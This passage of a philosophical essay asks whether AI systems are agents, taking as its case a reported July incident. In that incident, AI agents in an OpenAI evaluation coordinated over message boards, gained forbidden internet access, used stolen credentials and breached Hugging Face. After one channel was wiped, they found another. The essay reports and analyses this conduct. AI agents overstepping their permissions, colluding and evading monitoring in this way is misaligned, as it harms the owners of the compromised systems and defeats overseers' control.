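### Whether to call them agents at all

Some researchers would avoid the problem by no longer treating AI systems as agents. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency is a social relation and not a property of a model. They adopt an account from linguistic anthropology that gives agency two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it can have rights and duties. They compared six definitions from AI research in the 1990s and found that all six included control, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. Without accountability, they say, it makes no sense to describe models as having more or less agency.

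Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Whether people treat something as an agent depends on who they are and on the social setting.
2. To be an agent is partly to be something that others hold accountable.
3. So agency is a relation between a system and other people, not a property of the system.

The claim about people's judgements is well supported. In one experiment that Timaite and Castelle cite, only some of the people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent. But this disagreement doesn't make agency a social relation, just as disagreement about which mushrooms are poisonous doesn't make poison one. The argument therefore rests on the claim about accountability, which is a definition. This definition suits a court deciding who should pay for an accident better than it suits biology, since nobody holds a bacterium accountable. Flexibility, the other half of their concept,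 concerns what a system can do, regardless of who observes it.

The July incident raises a further difficulty because the agents held one another accountable. METR describes agents that apologised for false alarms, asked the group for consent, accepted a veto and pressed others to keep their promises. If being accountable to those you deal with makes you an agent, these were agents for one another. Timaite and Castelle could reply, as the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues do, that not everything can grant agency. They would then have to explain what entitles something to grant it. If a capacity does, agency depends on a property after all, and if somebody else granted the entitlement, the same question arises about that person.

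*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) divides systems into three groups. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, and at present only organisms do this. Agentic systems, such as language models with tools, give the impression of pursuing goals autonomously. Non-agentic systems are tools that don't give this impression. Gardner and Baulin call much of agentic AI "a sophisticated facade". A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and they argue that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics and may mislead researchers into trying to build vague mental states. Jaeger, who also bases agency on self-production, would avoid the term "AI agent" and replace "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry".

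The distinction between agentic and agential systems is useful because it lets people say that a language model works flexibly towards an end without implying that it maintains itself. But in July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems more than a week before OpenAI connected them with the intrusion, so their behaviour didn't depend on anyone seeing them as agents. The description in terms of arrays of numbers is equally true of the agents that joined the attack and the ones that refused. To tell them apart, you have to say what each was working towards.

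The best reply to those who want to drop the word "agent" is that it describes a difference in behaviour that researchers can measure. They can already measure goal-directedness in simple systems, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a measurable condition that any agent must meet. OpenAI has measured how often its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Timaite and Castelle could welcome this result because it shows how much depends on context, but the context changes what the models do, not just how people see them. The reply doesn't show that the word has to be "agent", and anyone worried about misleading the public could say "goal-directed system" instead.

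### Risk without real agency

Some commentators have found the incident less alarming because they think the models didn't really want anything. In *Going rogue*, Häggström quotes the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who said that if there was a failure, it wasn't "that the AI wanted to hack something". Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, says that the agents had developed no malicious intentions and were simply working within an inadequate system for scoring and detecting their actions. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* makes a similar argument against the headlines about "rogue AI". But Häggström himself considers the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence.

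The reassuring argument would be:

1. Only a real agent can be dangerous in the way that a determined intruder is.
2. Present AI systems are not real agents.
3. So they aren't dangerous in that way.

The problem is the claim about intruders. A burglar is harder to keep out than the wind because he tries the window if the door is locked. The July agents had this kind of persistence and plasticity. Even if they lacked agency in some deeper sense, that did not make Hugging Face's data any safer.

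The absence of malice does matter a little. A vandal might have wiped Hugging Face's machines, whereas METR describes an agent that decided against deleting or restarting them because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials.

The organisational account might reassure people who fear that an AI system will seek power or survival for its own sake. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that a system could seek access, resources and time as means to whatever it was doing, because these are useful for almost any goal, intrinsic or not. METR's analysis gives this worry some support, since METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as broadly interested in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

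It does require the behaviour to continue in situations nobody has yet observed. To judge whether it will, researchers have to study the system's inner organisation, which they can do without calling that organisation agency.

### Machines that maintain themselves

Gardner and Baulin think that agential systems deserve closer examination as an alternative to the agentic approach. Such a system would probably be hazardous in a new way. The July agents had a task and a limited budget, and their activity declined after many of the runs ended. A machine that had to keep rebuilding itself would need energy and materials for as long as it existed, whatever task people gave it. If it also reproduced with variations, selection would favour the copies that were best at obtaining resources, even if no engineer intended this, much as it favours bacteria that resist antibiotics.

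On the other hand, a machine that falls apart without supplies has an obvious weakness, because people can cut them off. A stored program survives being switched off, and anyone with a copy can start it again. Software is also much easier to copy than a body that has to build itself.

Some of the danger could arise well before machines fully produce themselves. A program that paid for its own servers would have a lasting need for money even if it made none of its own hardware. Safety rules that covered only self-producing machines would not apply to that program, or to robots with the "self-concern" that Sims recommends if they protected themselves but couldn't make their own parts. On the organisational account, a self-producing machine that regulated its dealings with its surroundings would be the first artificial agent. A functionalist would call it an existing kind of agent with a new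 and unusually persistent goal. On either view, engineers would have good reason to be careful about adding self-production.

### Who is responsible

OpenAI wrote that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the blunter headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that such language is convenient for AI companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility. Dooms likewise says treating the models as people shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny. Timaite and Castelle had already warned of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for their products by treating them as agents in their own right.

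The excuse is weak because people can be responsible for what other agents do on their own. If a dog bites a visitor, its owner can be to blame for leaving the gate open. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work. Timaite and Castelle cite legal research that applies the same idea to AI agents, which have no money to pay damages.

OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on having directed the attack, and its failures of oversight are failures whether or not the models are agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but didn't run it on this evaluation. The company says the system's current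 version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Denying that AI systems are agents wouldn't keep companies accountable either, because a company can just as easily blame an unforeseeable malfunction. Calling a system an agent may not shift much blame onto it. Timaite and Castelle cite a 2021 study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, which suggests that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. They also discuss a 2021 paper in which Zachary Kenton and colleagues called language models agents and still blamed their designers for the models' faults.

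To be responsible itself, a model would need more than the capacity to pursue goals, since nobody blames a bacterium for an infection. It would have to be able to understand a demand for reasons and answer it. Timaite and Castelle think that blaming today's models would be pointless because the models don't keep learning from experience. Engineers can retrain a model after it misbehaves, but this is closer to repairing it than to holding it accountable.

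Responsibility therefore stays with people for now, though it may be hard to divide. In July, OpenAI was both maker and user. When a customer uses a commercial system, the maker controls its training and many of its safeguards, while the customer chooses the task and often decides which files and accounts the system can reach. Each can reasonably be held responsible for what it controls.

### Interests without intrinsic goals

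A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others should take its interests into account. The organisational account might seem to rule this out for present AI systems:

1. A thing has interests only if events can be good or bad for it.
2. Events can be good or bad only for a thing with goals of its own.
3. A system that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own.
4. So a system that doesn't maintain itself has no interests.

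Someone who accepts the organisational account could still reject the second premise. If a machine could feel pain, the pain would be bad for it no matter who had set its goals. A defender of the premise might answer that only self-maintaining things can feel pain, but that claim about consciousness needs its own evidence. Intrinsic goals don't seem to be enough for moral status either, since bacteria have them on this account and few people think we owe bacteria anything.

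Other philosophers base interests on desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that "artificial language agents" have wellbeing, so that events can be good or bad for them. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty alone should greatly change how people treat these systems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several other authors who doubt that moral status requires consciousness. One of them, Ladak, concludes that a system with sufficiently complex preferences and goals might have moral standing without being conscious.

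If every frustrated goal harmed the system that had it, OpenAI would have harmed hundreds of agents in July just by giving them impossible tasks, which is hard to believe. A supporter of the desire view can avoid this conclusion by requiring more than the pursuit of a goal. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes one such requirement, "robust agency", which involves capacities like reflection and rational self-assessment.

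Some of the July records read like reflection. After promising to sacrifice its chance of passing, one agent carried out an "emotional check", noted its reluctance, and decided that fairness to the others required it to go ahead. But language models learn from human writing, so they could produce such a passage even if nothing mattered to them. The passage may be evidence of what influenced the agent's decision without being evidence of whether the outcome was good or bad for it. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model might represent the future consequences of its choices without having the beliefs and desires of a full intentional agent, and without any experience.

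The dispute about agency doesn't settle who has interests. A functionalist can hold that language models are agents but that nothing is good or bad for them. Someone who denies that they are agents still needs a theory of welfare before concluding that they have no interests. Even a global eliminativist could think that suffering matters, since the badness of pain doesn't obviously depend on the sufferer's capacity to act.

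### Where the views agree in practice

People who hold any of the three views could support most of the changes OpenAI has announced. It is isolating its models more thoroughly, monitoring more of their reasoning, rewarding them for stopping when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. An eliminativist would say that OpenAI is changing the conditions that produce the behaviour. A functionalist would say that it is changing the agents' goals and limiting how they can pursue them. On the organisational account, it is correcting standards that came from people.

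They also have reason to test safeguards in the same way, by checking whether a system finds another route when engineers block the first. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board in early July when it rebuilt the software service the agents had used to communicate. It then restarted its evaluations, and by 8 July new agents had found another way to leave messages.
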